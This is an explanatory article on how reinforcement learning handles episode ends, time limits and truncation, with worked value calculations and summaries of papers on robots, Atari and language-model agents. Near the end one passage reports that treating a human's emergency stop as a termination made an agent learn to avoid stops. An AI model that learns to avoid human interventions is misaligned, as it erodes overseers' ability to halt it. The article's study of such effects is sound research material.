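# Episode boundaries, time limits and truncation in reinforcement learning, and the misbehaviour they can cause

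## Steps, transitions and episodes

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models. The program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. Training produces a long stream of experience, which software cuts into pieces before a learning algorithm processes it. The position of the cuts matters because an algorithm can treat a cut as the end of all possible reward, even when only the recording stopped there.

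### One round of interaction

One example is the simulated humanoid robot in Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library that gives environments a common programming interface. The robot's task is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over.

The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, and the *observation* is the version of it that the agent receives. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019), which describes a football simulator for reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction. It defines the state as all the data the simulator returns, and an observation as any transformation of those data that a researcher feeds to the algorithm. According to the *Humanoid* page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, the robot's observation is a list of 348 numbers covering joint positions, speeds and forces. By default,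 the list omits the robot's position on the floor.

An *action* is the agent's choice at that moment, here 17 torques at the robot's joints. The environment returns a *reward*, which is a number. The humanoid gets 5 points for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for forward speed, minus small penalties for large torques and hard contacts. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability distribution over actions.

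In one *step*, the agent sees an observation, acts, and receives a reward and the next observation. A *transition* is the stored record of a step, containing the observation, the action, the reward, the next observation and one or two markers for whether the episode ended there. An *episode* is the sequence of steps between two resets of the environment. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the only two commands that move the simulation forward. "Reset" puts the environment into an initial state, and "step" carries out one action.

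### Return and value

An agent that chased only the next reward would lunge forward and fall. What it should maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.99, a humanoid that collected 5 points on every step forever would have a return of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. With γ = 1 the return would be infinite, which is one reason to discount. If every episode has a fixed length, the return is finite even without discounting, so γ = 1 can be used.

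No agent can wait forever to find out its return, so most algorithms learn to predict it. The prediction for a state s is the *value estimate* V(s), and the network that makes it is the *critic*. To train the critic, algorithms exploit the way returns nest inside one another: the return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later. The later return is still unknown, but the critic already has an estimate of it. Substituting that estimate gives the one-step target

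r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The algorithm then nudges V(s) towards the target. Suppose the critic currently puts the next state at 300. After a reward of 5, the target for the present state is 5 + 0.99 × 300 = 302. This use of a value estimate in place of rewards not yet observed is *bootstrapping*. It lets the agent learn after a single step instead of waiting for the episode to finish. The price is that estimates rest on other estimates, so whatever number the algorithm uses at the end of an episode works its way back to the steps before it.

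### Why training comes in episodes

Some tasks divide naturally into episodes. A game of chess ends, and the next one starts from the same position. Other tasks, such as keeping an industrial process at the right temperature, have no natural end, but researchers still divide them into episodes.

Resets get the agent out of dead ends. Without them, a robot that fell over in its first second would spend the rest of training on its back. Resets also vary the agent's experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that short stretches of experience from very different starting states can keep an agent from settling on a policy that suits only a small part of the state space. How much variety a reset adds depends on the environment. Gymnasium's humanoid, for example, always starts upright, with random noise of at most 0.01 added to its initial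 positions and velocities.

Another reason to limit episode length is that computing time is finite and some episodes would otherwise never end. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page for Atari lists several games, including *Breakout*, that stay frozen until the player presses the right button. An agent that never pressed it would stay in its first episode forever. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejects a proposal to drop the length limit altogether because an agent can go round in circles endlessly in games such as *Kangaroo*.

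### Termination and truncation

The return is often written as an infinite sum of rewards, but an episode ends after a finite number of steps. To make the formula apply to episodes, the end of the task is treated as entry into an *absorbing state*, a formal state that leads only to itself and normally gives zero reward. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 then becomes the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Without discounting, the sum is 3 whether it covers the first three terms or all of them. The finite and infinite sums are also equal with discounting, because the extra terms are all zero.

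*Termination* is an episode end that is part of the task, after which no further reward is possible. The absorbing state therefore has value 0, so the one-step target r + γV(s′) reduces to r.

*Truncation* ends an episode for a reason outside the task, even though more reward could have followed. The next state still has its ordinary value, so the target stays r + γV(s′). The most common truncation is the *time-out*, where the episode reaches a length limit. Using the wrong target can make value estimates very inaccurate, and older software made this mistake easy by reporting termination and truncation with a single flag.

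The choice of label also changes what the agent ought to learn. Towers and colleagues imagine a car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish is a termination, the best policy may cross the line so fast that the car would hit the wall a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which makes the last lap somewhat slower but keeps the car on the road.

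Many algorithms collect a fixed number of steps, update the policy, and then continue the same episode. Reaching the end of a collection window does not end the episode, and *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast reinforcement learning routines, handles these cutoffs separately from termination and truncation.

### Four endings

The humanoid's episode terminates when it falls, which the environment detects by checking whether the height of its torso has left the range from 1.0 to 2.0 metres. The robot could perhaps get up again and earn more reward. The designers chose to end the task at that point, and a user can switch the rule off, so termination is part of how the task is defined rather than a consequence of the laws of motion.

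If the humanoid does not fall, the episode stops after 1,000 steps. This is a truncation because nothing about the robot's situation changes at step 1,000. It may be in mid-stride, with as much reward ahead of it as at step 500. The *Terminations* page in the documentation for mjlab, a robot-learning framework, defines the same two endings. If the robot tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees), it counts as "fallen" and the episode terminates, while the "time_out" condition is explicitly marked as a truncation.

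A football match is harder to classify, because it too ends by the clock. In the simulator of Kurach and colleagues, a full match lasts 3,000 steps, representing the usual 90 minutes. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* page treats a time limit inherent to the task as a termination and a limit from outside it as a truncation, so the final whistle is a termination. This rule is better than the wording of Towers and colleagues, who describe termination as depending on the state and truncation as depending on time. Their wording would make the whistle a truncation, which seems wrong because a goal after it is worth nothing, and a team that is one goal up with a minute left should play differently from a team with an hour to go. The Farama page adds that when the time limit is inherent to the task, the agent's observation must include the time remaining. The football simulator's raw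 data include the number of steps left, as recorded in *GCS* (2022), a study of coordination between players.

The last case comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for using Atari games as reinforcement learning tasks. The original definition, in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), ends an episode when the game ends. But many of the games give the player several lives, and DQN, the best-known early Atari agent, was trained with episodes that ended whenever it lost one. In testing, it played until the game ended.

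Losing one life of five does not make further reward impossible, so by the definitions above it is not a termination. People who use the rule deliberately have the algorithm treat it as one, because a value of zero after each death teaches the agent to avoid dying. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. The documentation for *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework from Google, reports better scores in some of the simpler games, but also cites earlier work in which the rule did harm, partly because the agent cannot learn the real consequences of losing a life. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends ending episodes only at game over.

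EnvPool's *Atari* page, which documents software for running many games in parallel, describes a setting that ends the episode at each lost life but resets the game only when all the lives are gone. The next "episode" starts where the last one stopped, which stretches the usual meaning of the word. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes a similar option and says researchers must report using it because it strongly affects training.

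### How long is a step?

The length of a step is also a design choice. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and an agent that picked a joystick move for every frame would make many decisions that hardly matter. Researchers therefore use *frame skip*, in which the agent picks an action and the emulator repeats it for several frames, most commonly four, before the agent picks again.

With a frame skip of four, EnvPool's default limit of 27,000 agent steps equals 108,000 game frames, or 30 minutes of play. Sources give both numbers as the limit. An older edition of the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* set "max_episode_steps" to 108,000, although the setting counted frames. Anyone who took the name literally and used the same number in EnvPool would get episodes of up to two hours.

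The skip also differs between versions of the same game. In Farama's catalogue, 1,000 steps of *Adventure* cover 1,000 frames in one version, 4,000 in another, and about 3,000 in older versions that draw the skip at random from two to four. Reports of training length can be ambiguous in the same way. *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on hard exploration problems, distinguishes "game frames" from "training frames", which usually differ by a factor of four, and notes that it can be hard to tell which a published figure refers to.

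Robot simulators also use frame skipping. Each environment step in the humanoid task covers five steps of the physics engine and lasts 0.015 seconds, so the limit of 1,000 steps ends an episode after 15 simulated seconds.

Since the discount factor applies once per agent step, frame skip also changes how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99 a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. That is 4.6 seconds of an Atari game at a skip of four, and a little over one second with no skip.

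### The same terms for language models

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both those it has read and those it has written. Researchers who train such a model by reinforcement learning have to define what a step is, and their definitions vary.

The smallest step for a language model is a single token. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the usual definitions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode is one response. It terminates when the model produces its end marker, and it times out when the response reaches a token limit.

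Treating each token as a step fits less well when the model works as an agent that runs code, calls tools and reads the results, because a tool does nothing until it receives the whole command. *CAPO* (2026) treats the complete action as the step because the environment advances once per action, not once per token. *Agent-R1* (2025), a training framework, uses the round of interaction as its unit for similar reasons. In *Let It Flow* (2025), the unit is a "chunk", a stretch of tokens that ends in a tool call or in the completion of the task. The episode is the whole session in all of these schemes.

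| Term | Token as step | Turn as step |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and tokens so far | Task and everything exchanged so far |
| Action | Next token | One complete message or tool call |
| Usual episode | One response | One session |
| Termination | End marker | Agent declares the task finished |
| Time-out | Token limit | Turn limit, or a full context window |

Some setups combine features from different columns. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that token-level training can also handle sessions by appending the tool's reply to the text, though the next state is then no longer certain in advance. If a whole response is one step and the task needs only one response, the episode is a single step long, so there is no later state to bootstrap from.

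Agents of this kind often receive only one reward, at the end. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the last token the agent writes gets this reward and every earlier token gets zero. If γ is below 1, the effect of discounting then depends heavily on whether a step is a turn or a token. In a session of 20 turns with 500 tokens each, discounting by γ = 0.99 per turn leaves about 83% of the final reward at the first turn, while discounting by 0.99 per token leaves practically none of it at the first token.

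A *rollout* is a single run of the policy, whether one response or one session. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a rollout ends when the agent signals completion or reaches the turn limit. In both cases, automatic tests then inspect the environment and award 1 or 0. An agent that has finished the task but not signalled completion can therefore still score 1 at the limit, while an agent one turn short of finishing scores 0, the same as one that would never have succeeded.

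## Treating a time-out as the end of the task

If a learning algorithm sets the next state's value to zero at a time-out, the critic learns that all reward stops at the time limit. A single wrong variable in the code can cause this mistake. It raises no error message, but it can distort value estimates enough to reverse the agent's choices.

### The wrong target and the right one

The two versions of the one-step target differ only at a time-out:

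| What happened at this step | Wrong target | Right target |
|---|---|---|
| Episode continues | r + γV(s′) | r + γV(s′) |
| Termination | r | r |
| Time-out | r | r + γV(s′) |

Programs usually switch the future off by multiplying it by a flag. The Farama Foundation's page on time limits gives both versions as code. In mathematical notation, the wrong one is

r + γ(1 − done)V(s′)

where "done" equals 1 at every episode end. The right one is

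r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

where "terminated" equals 1 only if the task itself has ended.

### A worked example

Suppose a task never ends, every step gives a reward of 1, and every state looks the same to the agent. With γ = 0.99, the true value of any state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose the experimenter resets the environment every 100 steps and records each time-out as a termination. The agent cannot see how much time has passed.

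Of every 100 stored transitions, 99 have the target 1 + 0.99V and one has the target 1. The critic has a single number V to fit to all of them, so it settles where V equals the average target:

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

V = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and 99% of transitions do not end in a time-out, an agent that treats time-outs as the end of the task trains as if γ were 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. A reward then loses half its weight after about 34 steps instead of 69.

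Some algorithms average the complete returns they observe instead of bootstrapping, and they do worse in this example. The return is about 63 from the first step of an episode, because 100 rewards follow, and 1 from the last step. Averaging over all 100 positions gives an estimate of about 37.

With a limit of T steps, the one-step estimate equals the true value divided by 1 + 99/T. The same calculation for other limits gives:

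| Time limit | Estimate from one-step targets | Estimate from averaged returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 34 | 22 |
| 100 steps | 50 | 37 |
| 300 steps | 75 | 69 |
| 1,000 steps | 91 | 90 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 |

A limit of 1,000 steps looks fairly safe at this discount factor, but not at γ = 0.999. The true value is then 1,000, and a learner's estimate from 1,000-step episodes again settles at about half that.

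An underestimate does little harm if it lowers every option equally, but it can lead to a bad choice if one option is unaffected. Suppose the agent may leave at any step for a one-off reward of 60, which ends the task. Staying is worth 100, but the critic's estimate is 50, so the agent leaves and loses 40. Leaving one step later looks no better, since its estimated value is 1 + 0.9801 × 60, or 59.8. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the agent would correctly turn down the 60 but would still wrongly accept an exit reward of 95.

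If the signs are reversed, so that each step gives a reward of −1 and leaving gives −60, staying forever has a value of −100 and the agent should leave. But the critic estimates the value of staying at −50, so the agent stays. The error moves the estimated value of the future towards zero, which makes good prospects look worse and bad ones look better.

These figures assume that one transition in 100 is a time-out, but as Pardo and colleagues point out, that share depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that always takes the 60-point exit hardly ever reaches step 100, so its new data contain almost no time-outs. The target for staying one more step then rises to 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, and staying looks better than leaving. Once the agent stays, the time-outs return and it can go back to preferring the exit.

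### Partial-episode bootstrapping

The standard correction comes from Pardo and colleagues, who call it *partial-episode bootstrapping*. It treats the stretch between two resets as a fragment of a longer episode and uses the value estimate to stand in for the missing part. For an episode cut at step T, the value of the state at step t is the expected value of

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−t−1)R_T + γ^(T−t)v(s_T)

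Treating a time-out as the end of the task removes the last term. In the example, the target for the first step of a 100-step episode should be 63.4 from the observed rewards plus 0.366 × 100 = 36.6 from the last term, for a total of 100. The correction is simpler with one-step targets. Every transition has the target 1 + 0.99V, so the solution is V = 100 whatever the time limit.

In the paper's smallest experiment, which resembles the choice between staying and taking the exit, an agent moved around a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move cost 1 point, and episodes lasted at most three steps. When time-outs were treated as terminations, the agent headed for whichever goal was closer. With the correction, it learned to head for the more valuable goal despite the three-step limit in training.

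The main tests used two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Pardo and colleagues trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it. Training episodes stopped after 300 steps, while evaluation episodes could run for a million. The discount factor was 0.99, and each version ran with ten random seeds. For comparison, the researchers also trained the uncorrected version with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. The corrected version significantly outperformed standard PPO on both robots. One Hopper trained on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

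The same researchers also built Infinite Cube Pusher, a task with no natural end. The agent controls a ball and uses it to push a cube to a target. Each time the cube arrives, the agent earns 1 point and the target moves. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and evaluation episodes lasted 1,000. The corrected agent reached far more targets than the uncorrected one. A likely reason is that most training episodes contained only one success, so the agent had almost no way to learn the benefit of being well placed for the next target except from the value estimate at the time-out.

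The last experiment concerned *experience replay*, in which an algorithm keeps a large store of past transitions and learns from random samples of it. Zhang and Sutton had found that a store of the wrong size can badly slow learning. One of their tests was a grid with a fixed start and goal, a penalty of 1 point per step and a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result over 30 random seeds, with performance falling quickly as the store grew. When they bootstrapped at time-outs, learning was much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

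Their explanation is that old time-outs become misleading. An untrained agent wanders until the time limit and fills the replay buffer with transitions whose targets wrongly include no further penalty. As the agent improves, it reaches the goal sooner and time-outs become rare, but the old transitions remain, and a larger buffer keeps them for longer. With the corrected target, an old time-out is treated as an ordinary transition and does no harm.

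### How much the correction helps

Later results differ. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested the correction on simulated walking robots, using the default limit of 1,000 steps and TD3, an algorithm that uses experience replay. It found significant improvements, especially for the four-legged Ant and for HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily than the other robots. A robot that usually falls over after 200 steps rarely times out, so the correction makes little difference to its training.

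In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal at once. Episodes lasted up to 20 seconds at 50 steps per second, or 1,000 steps, and γ was 0.99. At each time-out, the algorithm added the critic's estimate of the remaining return to the reward. Training could succeed without this correction, but it greatly reduced the critic's error and raised total reward by roughly 10 to 20% on both flat and rough ground.

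The mistake was also more likely to matter in Rudin and colleagues' set-up than in most. PPO normally bootstraps at the end of each batch of experience, so a time-out at that point causes no trouble. Rudin and colleagues found that many implementations avoided the issue by assuming that time-outs happen only then or never. But their own robots took only 24 steps per batch, so one episode covered many batches and a time-out could happen anywhere within a batch.

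By contrast, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports more than 250,000 training experiments on five simulated control tasks, and handling time-outs properly seemed to make no difference. The paper suggests this is probably because the limit of 1,000 steps was quite high, and concludes that large limits need no special handling.

The worked example makes this plausible, because at 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99 the estimate is only 9% too low, and a shortfall shared by all actions does not change which one looks best. But Rudin and colleagues used the same limit, the same discount factor and a version of the same algorithm, and they saw a gain from the correction. The length of the limit alone therefore does not determine whether the correction will help. Using it is the sensible default, since it usually takes only a line or two of code.

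### What the correction needs

The correction needs the observation that followed the last action. Software that resets automatically may instead return the first observation of the next episode. The algorithm then uses the value of that starting state in place of the value of the state where the time-out occurred, although the two states may be very different.

Algorithms with experience replay must also store that observation. PPO uses its data soon after collecting them, so it can compute the value at a time-out once and add it to the reward. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for robot control, may reuse a transition much later. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots with SAC, explains that a value computed at collection time goes out of date because the critic has since changed, and so has the policy whose next action the estimate should assume. If the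 critic valued a state at 10 early in training and now values it at 90, a stored bootstrap term would still be based on 10. Storing the observation lets the algorithm recompute the estimate at every use.

Even with the right final observation, the critic's value estimate for it has to be usable. Suppose a robot always starts at the same end of a corridor, observes its position and times out at the same distance. The final position appears in the data only as a next state, never as the start of a transition, so the critic never trains on it directly and has to extrapolate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) warns that such estimates can be arbitrarily bad when there is too little data near the state and action in question. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough for the agent to experience what lies beyond the usual time-out point.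 Leaving position out of the observation, as Gymnasium's humanoid does by default, also helps, because the observation at step 1,000 is then much like the one at step 500.

The problem is harder when the only data are recordings of finished runs. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close a robot arm is to completing a task, using runs that ended either in success or in a time-out after 200 to 300 steps. A time-out might mean that the robot had failed for good, or that it had dropped a bowl and was about to pick it up again, and the recordings did not show which. Standard methods that count every time-out as a failure therefore underestimate how well the policy performs.

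Their method first estimates values from the successful runs. If a state in a timed-out run resembles one from a successful run, the method gives it the more optimistic estimate, which then spreads back to earlier states in the same run. The researchers tested this on a cloth-folding task, using 150 recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. They scored each method on how often it correctly predicted that a run would succeed within the time it actually took. The full method scored more than twice as high as the next best, which was the same method without the transfer of estimates between runs. It was somewhat worse at recognising hopeless runs, because a hopeless run can look like a promising one. Wang and colleagues list this over-optimism as a limitation.

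### Endings that are neither

The correction also assumes that the task could have continued immediately from the last state. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) studied a case where the task could continue only after a delay. They trained a one-tenth-scale racing car on a real track without human help. After a collision, a separate controller steered the car back to a drivable position before the learned policy took over again.

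Treating the collision as a termination discards all the reward the car could collect after recovering. Honda and colleagues call this a "hidden collision penalty", because it punishes collisions more than the reward function specifies. Treating the collision as a time-out makes the opposite mistake, because it counts the recovery as a single step and ignores the time lost.

They discount the value after recovery by the number of steps that actually passed. Suppose that value is 100, γ is 0.99 and recovery takes 60 steps, or three seconds at the car's 20 decisions per second. On top of the immediate reward, the termination target adds 0 and the time-out target adds 99. The correct addition is 0.99⁶¹ × 100, or about 54. If recovery took only 20 steps, it would be about 81, so the termination target is further off when the car recovers faster. In simulation and on the real car, the method produced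 substantially faster driving than the conventional alternatives. It also subtracts an estimate of the average reward to stabilise training, so the corrected target is not the only change from standard practice.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that treating a human's emergency stop as a termination made an agent avoid stops at the expense of its task, even when the fine-tuning reward was always zero. The paper's method therefore treats stops as truncations.

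### Zero after a real termination

When the task really has ended, zero is the correct value by definition, but its effect on the agent depends on the rewards it would otherwise receive. If those are usually positive, the agent learns to avoid ending the task because it would lose them, whereas if they are usually negative, it learns to end the task early to escape them.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested this by shifting the rewards of standard tasks. In one, the agent balances a double pendulum and the episode ends when it falls. The original reward is positive, with a maximum of 10 per step, so subtracting 10 made every reward zero or negative. An agent based on SAC scored about 8,660 before the shift and 36 after it, and one based on PPO dropped from about 5,500 to 36. Both had learned to let the pendulum fall because that ended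 the penalties.

Kobayashi proposes a different target at termination:

r + γV(s′) − U

The method keeps the estimate of the next state but subtracts a non-negative penalty U. The penalty is small when the final situation is steady and larger when it is still changing, as in a fall. With the shifted rewards, the SAC-based agent scored about 8,130 and the PPO-based agent about 6,020.

A test on a real robot gave a similar result. The robot was a chain of five motorised joints that hung from a bar and had to swing with all joints moving together. Rewards were negative, and an episode counted as a failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after failure was set to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible. It learned to swing properly only with the penalty, but each method had only three training runs.

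The reward explains these results better than the algorithm does. If every step brings a negative reward and falling prevents any more, falling at once is the best policy for the task as written. Shifting the rewards changes the best policy here, although Kobayashi says it should not. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, point out that adding a constant to every reward changes the problem in episodic tasks but not in tasks that continue indefinitely. The penalty works because it changes the task as written by assuming that endings are bad. That assumption is wrong when the ending is a success, and Kobayashi accepts some unnecessary exploration as the lesser harm.

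As a more explicit alternative, Wan and colleagues turned several walking tasks into continuing ones, in which a fall led to a 10-point penalty and a reset, and rewards kept counting afterwards. Agents trained this way did better on the continuing tasks than agents trained on the episodic versions. They fell more often, but the extra reward they collected more than made up for the penalties. A penalty written into the reward is visible and adjustable, whereas the penalty implied by termination depends on how much reward the agent expected to receive afterwards.

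### Running past the limit

Bootstrapping requires a critic, so it can't be used before one exists. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when pretraining a critic in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*. They trained a policy to imitate an expert, ran it, and trained the critic on the complete returns. Stopping those runs at the usual time limit would have produced the same underestimate as averaging truncated returns in the worked example.

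Their remedy is an *extended step limit*: let each run continue past the nominal limit T to a later step T_ext, until the rewards still missing hardly matter. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the error in the return from any step before T is at most

r_max × γ^(T_ext − T)/(1 − γ)

Choosing a tolerable error τ and solving for the new limit gives

T_ext = T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max)/ln γ

rounded up to a whole step. In the worked example, an error of at most 1 point in 100 requires 459 extra steps, so a 100-step episode becomes a 559-step one. The number of extra steps does not depend on the original limit, which makes the method cheap for long episodes and expensive for short ones. It also grows quickly with the discount factor: at γ = 0.999, the same 1% accuracy takes about 4,600 extra steps.

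Kernbach and colleagues tested their approach on 15 simulated robot tasks. Adding the extended limit reduced the total environment steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%, including those in the longer runs. The method requires an environment that can keep running past its limit, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not in a recording that has already stopped.

Removing time limits and resets altogether would also avoid the error, but it can lead to worse policies. Wan and colleagues ran four standard algorithms on five robot tasks without resets, then added resets with a small probability at each step. Overall, the policies learned with resets were significantly better. In one task, a humanoid that had to stand up stayed stuck in a small range of poor positions without resets, although it was physically able to leave them.

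## Time limits the agent cannot see or misjudges

When a time limit is part of the task, as in a football match, a value of zero at the limit is correct. But the right action then depends on how much time is left, and many environments leave this out of the observation. Language models have a related problem, because they often have to estimate how much room they have and how much a task will need.

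### State aliasing

In *state aliasing*, different states look identical to the agent. Here they differ only in the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues picture a task with a limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the same environment. Each action moves the agent down one copy, and the episode ends when it leaves the last one. An agent that can't see the time remaining sees where it is within a copy but not which copy it is in, so time-outs appear random to it.

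The earlier example task pays 1 point per step, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps. If the limit is part of the task, the true value is 63 with 100 steps left, 39 with 50 left and 1 with one left. A critic that cannot see the time left still settles at about 50 throughout, which is too low at the start, about right with 70 steps left, and too high from then on. Pardo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained an agent to balance a pole for 1,000 steps. The critic learned a value that declined towards the end of the episode when it could see the time left, but slowly learned a constant when it could not.

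### Three small problems

In Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It cannot leave B, and it loses 1 point on every further step there. Without discounting, a jump with k steps left earns 1 point and then loses k − 1, for a total of 2 − k. The total is 1 on the last step, 0 on the step before, and negative any earlier. In an episode of T steps, the best plan is to wait for T − 1 steps and then jump.

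An agent without a clock must follow the same rule every time it is in A. If the rule is to jump, it jumps immediately and ends up with 2 − T points. If the rule is to jump at random and T is at least 3, early jumps lose more points on average than late ones gain, so the agent can do no better than stay put for 0 points. At T = 2, an agent that flips a coin at each step averages 0.25 points, which is an exception to Pardo and colleagues' conclusion that it can do no better than stay put whenever T is greater than 1.

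In the grid with goals worth 50 and 20 points, the agent loses 1 point for each move and none for standing still. If the three-step limit is part of the task, the agent should walk to the nearest goal when it has enough time to get there and otherwise stand still. An agent that cannot see how much time is left sets off for the nearest goal even when it cannot arrive in time.

The agent trained by moving at random from random starting cells, so it passed through each cell with one, two or three steps left. Pardo and colleagues treat these as equally likely. One time in three, a move is therefore the last of the episode and its target is just −1. Otherwise the target also includes the discounted value of the next cell. For cells that are not next to a goal, the value settles at

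v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γ max v(s′)) + ⅓(−1)

where the maximum is over neighbouring cells. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.66 times the best neighbour's value, minus 1. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, and the rest follow from it. Ignoring the smaller goal, the formula gives:

| Moves to the larger goal | Learned value without a clock | True value with three steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
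| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 |

From four moves away, the agent can never reach the goal in time. The learned value there is still 12, because the next cell has a value of 19.7, which comes from visits with enough time left. Value spreads outwards in this way to cells from which the goal is out of reach. An agent that starts four moves away therefore walks towards the goal, loses 3 points and times out.

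A good policy for this grid works without knowing the time. The agent can walk if a goal is within three moves and otherwise stand still, whichever cell it starts from. It fails to learn this policy because bootstrapping mixes experience from different times. Algorithms that average complete returns avoid this problem, since no return from four moves away includes the goal's reward. They would still fail at the Last Moment problem, where the best policy depends on the time.

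A clock also helps an agent decide how much risk to take. In the Queue of Cars problem, a driver gets 1 point for reaching an exit nine slots away. Staying in the queue advances the car with a probability of 50%. Overtaking advances it with a probability of 80% but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. A driver one slot from the exit should overtake if only one step is left. If two steps are left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails. This plan succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away and trying again if necessary. PPO learned to adapt to the time left when it had a clock, but without one it learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves, which varied with the random seed.

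### Robots with a clock

Pardo and colleagues then compared PPO with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks. The clock was an extra number in the observation that gave the remaining time on a scale from −1 to 1. The time limit was 1,000 steps, except in a reaching task, where it was 50. Overall, the clock significantly improved performance and made training more stable.

At γ = 0.99, the versions with and without a clock often did equally well at first, but then the one without a clock levelled off, for example with Walker2d and the humanoid. As a robot learns not to fall, it reaches the time limit more often, so the critic receives more conflicting targets.

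At γ = 1, the version without a clock often failed badly. The conflict between targets is much larger without discounting. In a 1,000-step task that pays 1 point per step, the true value falls steadily from 1,000 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the value stays above 95 until about 300 steps before the end, so a constant estimate is nearly right for most of the episode.

With a limit of 300 steps, a one-legged Hopper that had a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which added to the distance it covered. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". Without a clock and with γ = 1, the Hopper learned to stand still and collect its bonus for staying alive. A likely reason is that standing still earned the bonus safely, while the critic's estimates were too poor for the Hopper to learn that hopping was worth the risk of a fall.

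Many agents do well without being told the time, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, the discount factor may be low enough to hide the problem, or the agent may seldom see the same state at different times. The observation may also reveal the time indirectly. For example, a robot that always starts in the same place and walks forward can roughly tell the time from its position. Leaving position out of the observation, which helps when the limit is external, removes this clue.

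### A clock for the critic alone

It is also possible to tell the critic the time without telling the policy. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, were investigating a different method for making training less noisy, and found that errors in the critic mattered more. One cause was that most critics ignored the fixed time limit of the standard tasks. Their *horizon-aware value function* has the network produce two numbers for each state and combines them with the time left:

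V(sₜ) = (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−t)) × r̂(sₜ) + V′(sₜ)

r̂ is roughly the average reward per step from here on. The sum in brackets is the number of steps left, with later steps counting for less. V′ is a correction for the particular state. In the task that gives 1 point per step, r̂ = 1 and V′ = 0 give the correct value at every step. The formula already accounts for how value shrinks towards the end, so the network does not have to learn it.

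Tucker and colleagues added this critic to TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and ran each version with five random seeds. The modified version outperformed both standard TRPO and the more elaborate methods they were investigating. It also compared well with a version whose critic received the time as an ordinary input.

This approach would still fail on the Last Moment problem, because the policy itself needs a clock to jump at the right moment. But a policy without a clock has no direct way to time a last-second dive, which is an advantage in many applications.

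### When the clock makes behaviour reckless

The Hopper's dive is the right move if nothing after step 300 counts. But the robot would fall if the simulation continued, so Pardo and colleagues consider the policy unusable for a robot that has to keep going. For such robots they recommend partial-episode bootstrapping, which treats the time limit as external to the task.

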